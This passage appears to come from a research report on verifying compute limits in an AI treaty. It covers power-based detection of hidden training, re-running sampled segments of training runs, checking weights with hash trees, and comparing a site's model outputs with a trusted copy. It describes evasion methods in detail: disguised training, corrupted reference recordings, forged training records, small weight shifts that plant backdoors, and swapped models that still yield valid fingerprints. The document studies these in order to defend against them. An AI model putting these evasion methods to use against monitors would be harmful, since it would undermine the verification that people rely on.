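Identifying the kind of computation mostly means distinguishing training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, while inference involves only the forward pass. The verifier can see this difference in how the power changes from moment to moment, but not in the total energy.

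For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that supply a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. The researchers then fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort the recordings. It correctly identified 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work when tested only on models it had not seen before.

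The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise because the chip spends much of that time waiting for its memory, which makes the current dip briefly. Most of the useful signal was at fairly low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a verifier might be able to use much cheaper equipment.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they fitted the classifier to the other three and tested whether it recognised the one left out. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which mixed a small amount of training into a large amount of inference. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers designed that rule after they knew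 which disguise the classifier had missed, so this result is weaker evidence than the others. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, although a state determined to hide a run might accept that.

The chips' own sensors provide more kinds of information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip types, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, monitoring thousands of chips would produce many false alarms.

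Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting the classifier to catch them. They ended with 20 families of disguise, and the classifier caught every one it had been fitted on. When they left a family out of the fitting, it caught 92% on average, but only 43% and 87% for two families designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. A state's intelligence service might obtain this knowledge, so these lower figures seem the most relevant for a treaty. Disguised training on several chips at once was easier to detect, with at least 99.6% caught. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the tests used at most eight, all in one machine.

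An operator could also falsify the readings, because they pass through its software. Rahman and Tajdari say their method requires hardware that prevents tampering with the readings and signs them before sending them to the verifier. A test on one desktop computer shows how an external meter could complement the chip's sensors. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts more at the wall socket than the AI chip's sensors measured. During some kinds of disguised training, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy and the AI chip's sensors missed this extra work.

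Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is the hardest thing for an evader to disguise, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But a verifier can use this difference only if it knows how many tokens the chips processed. Otherwise, a chip that trains on one million tokens may use as much energy as one that processes three million tokens during inference.

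### Comparing a chip with a recording of permitted work

A classifier learns from examples of training, so it may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which inspectors record permitted activity on the operator's own chips and later investigate anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of current recordings. The chip was permitted to run inference with a small language model or sit idle. The monitor learned only from recordings of this permitted activity, which Kimpson calls the reference.

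The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within permitted inference. The monitor found all 188 of the episodes that counted, usually within about three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as found too. Kimpson used the same type of disguise for every episode and did not adapt it to the monitor.

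The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but with so little data, the true rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour. A real data centre would also serve many models to a changing number of users, and the reference would have to cover every kind of work that the operator declares.

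An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

The greatest weakness is the reference. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, they will usually notice, because the monitor will sound an alarm whenever that work runs. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. When the reference had no recordings of idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

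A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor misses training and gives no sign of a problem. Some of the reference recordings are used to model permitted work, and the others set the alarm level, which is how unusual activity must be to cause an alarm. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work, and it raised no extra alarms. An operator could try to cause this deliberately by training while the inspectors record, but an honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson included idle time only in the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

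Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves. This would have exposed the mistake with idle time, after which the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But the monitor with 5% training in its reference still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run completely, so a test with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault. The test therefore has to include training about as hard to spot as a real evader's. Inspectors also need a way to be sure that the operator isn't training while they make the reference, and Kimpson did not test one.

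### Metering a whole data centre

A probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether one meter on the supply to a whole facility could detect training. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, typically repeating the cycle about once a second. The facility's power rises and falls with this cycle. Inference requests arrive at irregular times, so the power used for inference should fluctuate less regularly.

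The length of the cycle varies because slow chips and congested connections can delay a step. The researchers therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the samples without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

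These results come from simulated power data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference pattern themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, there will be more false alarms.

They also tested eight ways to disguise the cycle, at 46 settings in total, and the method still detected at least 95% of samples at 43 of them. Only extreme changes to the amount of work in each step were effective, and the best version hid 73% of the five-minute samples. But a real run lasts much longer than five minutes, and over a full day the verifier would catch 87% of runs that used this disguise, with false alarms for about 0.1% of innocent facilities. Nearly all the rest would go undetected however long the verifier watched. In a test with a very small language model, training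 with the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. That would be a serious drawback for a large run, if it holds at that scale.

Other activities can have a power cycle similar to that of training. The researchers simulated five loads that produced no trained model, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a chip's power controller. Classifiers more elaborate than the basic method labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. The method also can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, so it works best at a facility that is supposed to do no training.

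Batteries or other energy storage could smooth out swings in power before they reach the meter. Operators may install storage anyway, because large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could then put a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

The method could still work when the operator splits a run across several sites. Even if the sites exchange updates only every few hundred steps, the chips within each site normally exchange results at every step, so each site's power should still show the cycle. However, the researchers searched only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and a step in the running example takes ten seconds. The verifier would have to also search for slower cycles, which means analysing longer stretches of data.

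### Using one site's reference at another

Whether a verifier can monitor three sites with a single reference depends on what the reference contains.

Measurements of energy per operation seem to transfer well between chips of the same model. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2% to 3%. They did not test other chip models or different cooling systems, where they expect larger differences. *PAL* (2024) describes significant differences in speed among supposedly identical GPUs in five clusters of 400 to 27,000 GPUs each. Slow GPUs tended to stay slow, so a verifier could in principle correct for each one's speed. But *PACER* (2026) found that a single GPU's speed also varies considerably over time when it runs language models, and a one-off calibration would not capture that.

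Classifiers can work well on chip types they were not fitted to if the verifier fits them to enough different hardware. Rahman and Tajdari fitted a classifier to eight of their nine chip types and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each type in turn. Accuracy on undisguised work was 100% for eight types and over 99% for the other. A classifier fitted to a single type of data-centre chip achieved more than 90% on other data-centre types, but one fitted to a consumer chip often got less than half right on data-centre types. Transfer was less reliable for disguised training. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tried them on new recordings from an H200. They made different mistakes, and the verifier would not have known in advance which to expect. One missed a hidden training run entirely, and the other caught it but labelled all of one permitted type of inference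 as training.

A recording of permitted work may become invalid even at the site where the inspectors made it. Kimpson's test, using about four minutes of inference from one day as a reference, flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the original run. A reference that included several days was much more stable. Nobody appears to have tested such a recording on a second chip, let alone in a second data centre.

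Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. The operator could not corrupt them, but they would have to be valid for the operator's chips too. Recording at the operator's site removes that requirement but gives the operator a chance to interfere. For the three-site run, it is probably safer at present to record at each site, over several days and with inspectors watching. This takes about three times as much work as using a shared reference, but a corrupted recording would undermine verification at only one site instead of all three.

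## Re-running parts of a declared training run

Researchers have used power readings to calculate limits on hidden work, but those limits assume that the declared work really ran. A verifier can test this by repeating some of the work. If the same code starts from the same weights and processes the same text in the same order, it should produce almost the same new weights. Re-running a small, randomly chosen part of a training run can therefore provide evidence about the whole run.

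### The procedure

The operator has to keep suitable records during training. It divides the run into segments, each perhaps 100 steps long, and saves a checkpoint at the end of each one, including the state of the optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far to shift each weight. The operator also records the code, the order of the text, and the random seeds, which are the numbers from which a computer generates its apparently random choices. The check then has four steps:

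1. The operator computes hashes of all these records and gives them to the verifier. A hash is a short string that changes if any bit of the data changes, so the operator cannot alter the records later without the verifier noticing. Values handed over in advance for this purpose are called a commitment.
2. Only then does the verifier pick segments at random.
3. The operator supplies the records for those segments to a machine that the verifier trusts, for instance in a small computing facility that both sides have secured. The machine checks the records against the hashes.
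4. The machine loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, repeats the steps, and compares its final weights with the declared ones.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the mismatch relative to how much the segment changed the model:

error = distance between the re-run's final weights and the declared ones ÷ distance the weights moved during the re-run

A perfect match gives an error of 0. If the operator skipped the segment and submitted the same weights for its start and its end, the error is 1.

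The run in the example has about 300,000 steps, or 3,000 segments of 100 steps. At two bytes per weight plus eight for the optimiser's state, one checkpoint takes up 4 terabytes, and all 3,000 take up 12 petabytes. Re-running one segment takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or a little over eight hours on 1,000 of the example's chips.

When the three sites exchange updates at every step, each segment contains work from all of them. The trusted machine must either repeat all of that work or repeat one site's share, take the other two sites' updates from the records, and check those separately. DiLoCo makes this easier because each site works alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. A verifier could re-run one site's steps between two exchanges, then check that the sites' updates were averaged correctly, which takes very little computation.

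### Early versions and how to forge a record

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this kind of check to stop people from falsely claiming to have trained a model. They counted a false record as a forgery only if producing it took less computation than honest training. That definition is too narrow for a treaty, since a state might be willing to use more computation on a forgery than the declared run would have needed. In 2023, Shavit proposed a version for rules on large training runs. Baker and colleagues credit that proposal with the idea that chips could securely log some values during training, which the re-run would have to reproduce.

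Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers found ways to construct records that pass the original check using less compute than honest training. This is possible because a re-run shows only that the declared work leads to the declared result. The verifier also needs to know that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing that work. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore combines re-runs of a few segments with less compute-intensive tests that a verifier can apply to every segment.

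An operator could train a model in secret and attach its final checkpoints to the records of an innocent run. Only the segment where the two runs join would be false, and a verifier that re-ran 60 of the 3,000 segments would have a 2% chance of picking it. But the weights would probably jump at the join, so the verifier can look for unusually large changes between checkpoints. It also has to check that the segments form a single chain. In *OVIG* (2026), each segment starts from the committed state in which the previous one ended, and the chain runs from the declared starting weights to the delivered model. Nguyen and colleagues' method does not yet require this, so an operator could submit genuine records of one run with a model from another.

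A subtler forger chooses the starting weights or the order of the training data so that real training steps lead to a model prepared in advance. The verifier can block this attack by requiring the operator to use starting weights and a data order that are verifiably random. However, a random order is impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

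The operator can also cheat in the code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that overwrites the weights with numbers hidden in the data. A re-run would produce the same weights, so it would not expose the cheating. They suggest that the verifier supply the outer structure of the program and substitute its own method of calculating the updates, to see whether the result stays the same. They caution that such defences are rules of thumb that have had little experimental testing, and that someone may find an attack that gets past all of them.

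### How many segments to check

Suppose that a share p of the records is false. If the verifier picks one record at random, it misses the fraud with probability 1 − p. If it makes k independent picks, it misses every time with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 at random, it has about a 4% chance (0.999^3200) of missing every false record, and so about a 96% chance of catching the fraud. These chances do not depend on the total number of records. A verifier that never picks the same record twice does slightly better, but the difference is small unless it checks a large share of the records.

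Most violations of a compute limit would need far fewer checks. If the operator used one site for three weeks to train something else and invented records to fill the gap, 20% of the run would be false, and 14 checks would expose it with 96% probability. If 5% of the run were false, 59 checks would give a 95% chance of detection. The 0.1% case is only 3.6 × 10^22 operations, too few to matter under the hypothetical treaty's compute limit. It would still matter to a verifier who also cares about what the model learned, because a small amount of harmful text can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

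The amount of work needed to check a run depends on how finely the operator divides it. If each step is a separate record, 3,200 checks repeat about 1% of the work and take 1,000 chips 11 days, but saving a full checkpoint at every step would take 1.2 million terabytes. With 100-step segments, storage is manageable, but 0.1% of the run is only three segments out of 3,000. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, the verifier would have to repeat nearly two thirds of the run.

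*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into blocks by model layer as well as by step. This produces more records, each small enough to check on a machine that could not hold the whole model. It does not help much against a brief intervention. In one calculation, a client who checks half of all the blocks has only about an even chance of noticing that an operator altered 10% of the weights at a single step.

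The formula also depends on how the verifier picks segments to check. Nguyen and colleagues let the operator commit after each pass through the training data and then delete the records that nobody picked, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once the operator has seen all the picks, it can invent the rest of the run because it knows that nobody will check it. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the operator can't use past picks to predict later ones.

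The verifier must pick steps independently as well as unpredictably. Suppose the 300 false steps in the example form one continuous stretch. Checking 3,200 steps scattered at random still gives the verifier a 96% chance of hitting the stretch, but checking 32 blocks of 100 consecutive steps, which is the same amount of work, gives it only about a 3% chance.

Finally, the formula assumes that a false record always fails when the verifier checks it. If only half of them fail, the 96% drops to 80%. Nguyen and colleagues saw this happen once in experiments with small networks of up to 500,000 weights. The forger had stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the error was low enough to pass. Their results otherwise roughly matched the formula. With ten checks per run, 31% to 49% of runs with 10% invented records passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%, and no run with 50%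 invented records passed. They did not test forgers who design records to survive a re-run.

### Why an honest re-run can disagree

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result even when each step is rounded correctly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the 16-bit numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which this format cannot represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the final sum is 0.

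A chip splits a long sum among many circuits, and different chips split it differently. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips, the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020. Engineers call this variation nondeterminism, although much of it is repeatable on the same chip with the same software.

These differences grow during training because every step builds on the last. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips, using the manufacturers' standard software and 4-bit numbers. Both runs started with the same weights and used the same text, but their prediction errors differed from the first step onward. The typical difference over 200 steps was about 1%, and the largest was 20%. A verifier who repeated a whole run would therefore end up with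 different weights even if the operator was honest. Re-running short segments limits the drift, because each check starts again from a declared checkpoint.

Using the same chips as the original site would help, but the verifier might need a different set for each of the three sites. Matching the chips may still not be enough, because the way software divides a sum also depends on how many chips share the work. A trusted facility with 1,000 chips would not normally add numbers in the same order as 30,000 chips. The order in which the sites combine their updates also matters.

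*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism (getting the same bits again on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting them on different hardware). Determinism helps AI companies find faults, so they already have reason to want it. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic training software with minimal loss of speed, but *DASH* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 37.9% for an existing deterministic mode. A verifier with different chips needs reproducibility, or must accept results that are close but not identical.

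### Accepting results within a tolerance

A verifier who accepts results that are close but not identical has to set an error limit. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran segments of their own honest training and set the limit at ten times the largest error they saw. For one type of image network, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, an operator could pass the check with weights that were wrong by most of the distance they had moved during the segment.

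*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) gets much tighter limits by checking individual operations inside a model, such as one matrix multiplication. The operator runs the model and commits to the result. If a challenger repeats the computation and the result differs too much, the two sides divide the computation into parts and find the first part on which they disagree. They repeat this within that part until a single operation remains, which takes little compute to check.

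Yao and colleagues use two kinds of limit for that last check. The theoretical limit, calculated from the rules of rounding, never rejects an honest result but is loose. The measured limit, based on measurements on several types of chip, is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models, but a committee with an honest majority has to apply it. The researchers then tried to change models' answers with small alterations that stayed within the limits. On a language model, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded under the theoretical limits and none succeeded under the measured ones. The measured limits also caused no false alarms.

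These tests used 32-bit numbers and covered only the outputs of finished models with public weights. Training is harder to check because errors carry over from one step to the next, and much of it uses 16 bits or fewer. Jin and colleagues found that with 16-bit numbers, a model's internal results often differed between honest runs by as much as an attacker would need to alter them to change its answers, so no limit could reliably separate honest runs from attacks. With 32-bit numbers, the differences between honest runs were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

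Their results for training were more encouraging, even with 16-bit numbers. Planting a backdoor with a single direct change to the weights required a change far larger than the honest error. But an operator could instead make a small change in every segment. Suppose the limit is an error of 0.01 and the operator shifts the weights by that much in the same direction in all 3,000 segments. Every segment would pass, yet the shifts would add up to 30 segments' worth of movement. Ordinary training might undo some of this, and it is unclear whether anyone could use this method to produce a particular behaviour.

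### Reproducing every bit

If the re-run has to match exactly, there is no such room. One way to get an exact match is to let the operator train normally and have the verifier imitate the operator's chips. Badash and colleagues ran carefully chosen calculations on Nvidia chips to work out the order in which the matrix circuits add numbers and where they round. They then wrote a program that produces the same bits on an ordinary processor. The verifier needs to know only which chip the operator used, and the operator's training does not slow down.

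However, the program covers only one operation. The largest test multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and one training step in the example contains as much arithmetic as almost 900 million such multiplications. Ordinary processors are much slower than AI chips at this work, so imitation seems better suited to settling a dispute about one operation than to re-running segments.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, extended the idea to a complete pass through a language model, including the approximations that chips use for functions such as exponentials. Unmodified inference software usually gave the same results to the last bit when Cankaya fixed the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the way several chips shared the work, and the number of requests processed together. Most of these rarely change, so the operator would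 have little extra to record.

The only real randomness Cankaya found came from atomic additions, in which parallel parts of a program add to the same total in whatever order they finish. These have become rare in inference software, but according to Rhyner and colleagues they are common in the backward pass of training. The result for inference therefore probably does not carry over to ordinary training runs. An operator would first have to switch to software that avoids atomic additions.

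Donaghy and colleagues changed the training software. Their program performs additions in the same order on every kind of hardware, and it keeps the text in the same order however many chips take part. They used it to train a language model called Open-1B, and released the data, a hash for each step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any step on one machine, which does the work of all 48 original chips in turn. At the original pace, this would take roughly 20 minutes per step on a single H100, and the whole run would take more than three years. The researchers therefore want many volunteers to check different steps.

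This approach also eases the storage problem. A verifier can pick a single step, have the operator recreate its starting point from the checkpoint before it, and compare the result with the hash for that step. This works only if the software reproduces every bit, because any difference changes the hash. But if the verifier picks thousands of steps, the operator would have to repeat much of the run.

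The main drawback is speed. With the same slowdown, the example's run would take almost six months instead of 35 days. Computing the hashes took another six seconds per step, about a fifth of the total time, though the researchers expect to eliminate most of this. They also trained with 8-bit numbers to save time, and the model predicted text somewhat worse than a 16-bit version. By the 6 × P × D formula, the example's run would use about 9,000 times as much compute as theirs.

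Rhyner and colleagues found a more efficient way to make training with 4-bit numbers reproducible. Products of such short numbers can often be added without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software checks for rounding and, where it occurs, redoes the calculation with exact arithmetic. A model had identical weights after 200 training steps on AMD and on Nvidia chips. In a separate test on AMD chips, changing the number of chips during the run made no difference either. The method depends on properties of very short number formats, and nobody has shown that it works over a full training run.

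| Method | What it covers | Largest test | Hardware | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (tolerance) | Fine-tuning and inference | 14 billion weights | AI chips, with re-runs on ordinary processors | 11% to 36% more training time for language models |
| Yao and colleagues (tolerance) | Inference | 8 billion weights | Four types of Nvidia chip | 0.3% more time |
| Badash and colleagues (exact) | Matrix multiplication | 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | Three generations of Nvidia chip, imitated on ordinary processors | None |
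| Cankaya (exact) | Inference | 4 billion weights | Four types of Nvidia chip, imitated on ordinary processors | Keeping a few extra records |
| Donaghy and colleagues (exact) | Training | 1.6 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 48 H100s, with replay on Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | About 5 times slower, plus hashing |
| Rhyner and colleagues (exact) | Training with 4-bit numbers | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and Nvidia chips, up to four at a time | 12% to 61% more time per step with larger inputs |

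For a run like the example, tolerance is the more realistic choice today because the operator could keep its existing software. Exact re-execution would be worth the overhead if the verifier worries about small changes to the model's behaviour. That overhead may also become much smaller if training moves to shorter number formats.

### What a match leaves open

If every segment the verifier picks matches to the last bit, that is good evidence that the declared starting weights, text and code lead to the declared model. It doesn't show what else the operator's chips did. The operator could have produced exactly the same records by training the declared model a year earlier, or on chips at a hidden site, and using the three declared sites for something else.

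The verifier can at least narrow down when the work took place. The commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date. To show that it did not exist much earlier, the verifier could send the operator a new random number every day and require the operator to shuffle the next day's text with it. Baker and colleagues mention this kind of constraint. It would not show where the work took place.

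A match does not confirm the compute figure either. The operator might declare the same work twice under different names, which the verifier can find by looking for near-duplicates. Declared operations that the chips never performed are harder to detect. For example, the operator could submit code that recalculates all the activations, which brings the declared total to 4.8 × 10^25 operations. If it instead kept the activations in memory, it would need only 3.6 × 10^25 operations and could still get the same weights. It could then use the other 1.2 × 10^25 operations, as much as one site's whole share of the training, on another model. A power meter might not reveal this, because the hidden work could use the electricity that the recalculation would have needed.

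## Checking that two sites hold the same model weights

Re-running segments can show that the declared work produces a particular set of weights. The verifier must still check that all three sites hold those weights and run the model those weights define. Whether the sites hold the same weights depends on what "the same" means, because two files can agree in one respect and differ in another.

### Four properties that come apart

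A claim about weights can concern any of four properties:

1. Number and size: the model has 400 billion weights and takes up 800 gigabytes.
2. Exact identity: two files agree in every bit.
3. Descent: one set of weights comes from another through further training or conversion.
4. Equivalent behaviour: two models give the same answers to the same inputs, or nearly the same.

These differ in three common cases. In the second, the operator has fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further on a small dataset.

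| Case | Number and size | Exact identity | Descent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy stored at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 | Same number, half the size | No | Yes | Nearly the same |
| A lightly fine-tuned copy | Same | No | Yes | The same on most inputs, perhaps very different on a few |
| Two runs that differ only in rounding | Same | No | Neither comes from the other, but both come from the same starting weights | Similar quality, often different wording |

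An exact-match check fails in all three cases, so the verifier learns little from a mismatch alone. The operator probably made the 8-bit copy just to save memory, but the fine-tuned copy might contain a backdoor. An operator can even reorder a model's internal units, along with the weights that connect them, which changes much of the file but leaves the model's answers the same apart from rounding.

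The verifier can check the first case exactly. Converting weights from 16 to 8 bits is a fixed calculation, so a trusted machine can repeat it on the declared 16-bit weights and compare the result with the 8-bit file. The machine needs the operator's conversion program, because there are many ways to choose the rounding scale.

Fine-tuning takes more work to check. Jin and colleagues start from a base model whose hash the provider has published, and re-run sampled blocks of the fine-tuning on a trusted machine to test whether it turned that model into the declared one.

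If there are no such records, the verifier can compare the weights directly. Two models that started from different random weights are unlikely to have similar values in the same positions, so a close resemblance suggests a common origin. The resemblance doesn't show which model came first, and an operator could hide it by reordering the units.

In the third case, which includes Rhyner and colleagues' runs on AMD and on Nvidia chips, the verifier has no short calculation to repeat. The verifier could reasonably accept either version of the model as the result of the declared training, but could not use one to confirm the exact weights of the other.

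### Hashes and hash trees

To compare two 800-gigabyte files directly, someone would have to bring them to one place. With hashes, each site only has to send 32 bytes. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to construct two different files that produce the same hash under a modern hash function.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, also lets the verifier check part of a file. The site cuts its file into 800,000 pieces of 1 megabyte and hashes each piece. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 400,000 hashes, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. This takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 (about 1.05 million) is the smallest power of two above 800,000.

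To check one piece, the verifier needs the piece and 20 hashes, one from each round, totalling only 640 bytes. It hashes the piece, joins the result with the neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the final hash matches the root, the piece was part of the file the site used to compute the root.

If two sites' roots differ, the sites can compare the hashes one level down and follow a branch where the hashes differ. After 20 levels they reach a piece that differs. This helps if a disk fault has damaged one piece. But if one site has fine-tuned its whole copy, nearly every piece will differ, and the search shows only that the copies differ.

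Checking random pieces is weaker than computing the whole root on a machine the verifier trusts. If 1% of the pieces are wrong, 300 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if only a single piece is wrong, the chance of picking it falls to about 0.04%. Computing the whole root would expose the change in either case. Hashing the whole file takes little time compared with training, and Jin and colleagues speed it up by hashing many chunks in parallel on the AI chips.

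The sites also have to hash the same version of the weights, arranged in the same way. Each site spreads the model over many chips, and two sites may divide it differently or save it in different file formats, so they need to agree on one order for the weights and one number format. If the sites use DiLoCo and exchange updates every 500 steps, their copies will normally differ for most of the 83 minutes between exchanges, so the verifier would have to ask for a hash of the shared weights after a particular exchange. In Decoupled DiLoCo, groups of chips receive the shared weights at different times, so the request would have to specify a version number instead of a time.

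Even a perfect match is weak evidence about where the weights are, because one site could compute the root and send it to the others. Asking a site for random pieces doesn't solve this, because a site without the weights could fetch a 1-megabyte piece from another site over a 1.3-gigabit-per-second link in about six milliseconds, plus the travel time. The verifier could also send a fresh random number and ask for a hash of that number together with the whole file, but any site that has the file could compute the answer for the rest. To be sure that a particular site holds the weights, someone has to compute the hash there, on equipment the operator does not control.

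### Comparing a model's replies with a trusted copy

A site can keep the declared weights on a disk while its chips run something else. To link those weights to what the chips are running, the verifier can examine the model's outputs.

The simplest test is to send the same prompt to the site and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the replies. However, rounding differences can change one token, and every later token depends on the ones before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token. Requiring an exact match would therefore fail many honest operators.

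Karvonen and colleagues developed a test, Token-DiFR, that allows for such differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total, so that replies vary. A verifier that knows the seed used to generate these numbers can reproduce them exactly, so only the scores can still differ.

The verifier then feeds the operator's whole reply through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, it works out which token it would have picked after the operator's earlier tokens, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. If it would have picked the same token, the result is 0. Otherwise it calculates how far the operator's token fell short:

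gap = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_o + T × g_o)

Here s is the model's score for a token, g is the random number added to it, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers count. The letters v and o refer to the verifier's token and the operator's. If the totals are 7.31 for the verifier's token and 7.29 for the operator's, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, though it probably couldn't explain a gap of 3.

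The verifier caps very large gaps so that one odd token can't decide the outcome, and averages the rest over many tokens. To set the alarm level, it first measures the average gap in honest runs on different chips. The trusted copy can process all the tokens at once, so checking a reply is typically three to five times as fast as writing it.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, with about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's. The test needed no more than 300 tokens to separate honest runs almost perfectly from runs with weights stored at 4 bits. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. These figures assume a false-alarm rate of around 1%.

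A verifier who doesn't know the seed can check how likely the operator's tokens are on average, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated this check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched that of the model the operator was supposed to run. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

The test is less sensitive when sites use different hardware. When the researchers accepted both A100 and H200 chips as legitimate, the normal variation for the 30-billion-weight model was wide enough to hide the smallest deviations, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One legitimate but different software package caused gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory. With matching chips and software, the test worked well again. For the three-site run, the verifier should therefore set a separate alarm level for each type of chip.

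The researchers did not test fine-tuned copies. If fine-tuning changes the scores throughout, the test would probably detect the change, given enough tokens. But a copy with a backdoor might choose the same tokens as the declared model on every prompt that doesn't trigger the backdoor, and the verifier would see nothing wrong.

A second method in the same paper, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The operator records the model's internal values during generation, compresses them into a short fingerprint, and sends it with the reply. The verifier computes a fingerprint from the trusted copy and measures its distance from the operator's. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. An earlier fingerprinting method, *TOPLOC* (2025), needed 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues reduced this kind of overhead by 25% to 75%.

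Fingerprints have a serious weakness if the verifier wants to know which model the chips are running. They show that the declared model could process the text, but not that it wrote it. An operator could write replies with an undeclared model, then run them through the declared one and send valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR would catch this, since the undeclared model would often choose different tokens from those the declared model would choose. Using both methods together is probably safest.

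Both methods need a trusted copy of the weights. Anyone can use either method on a published model, but if the weights are secret, the operator has to put them on a machine that both sides trust.

### Proving a reply without showing the weights

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a trusted copy of the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, for example the root of a hash tree. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

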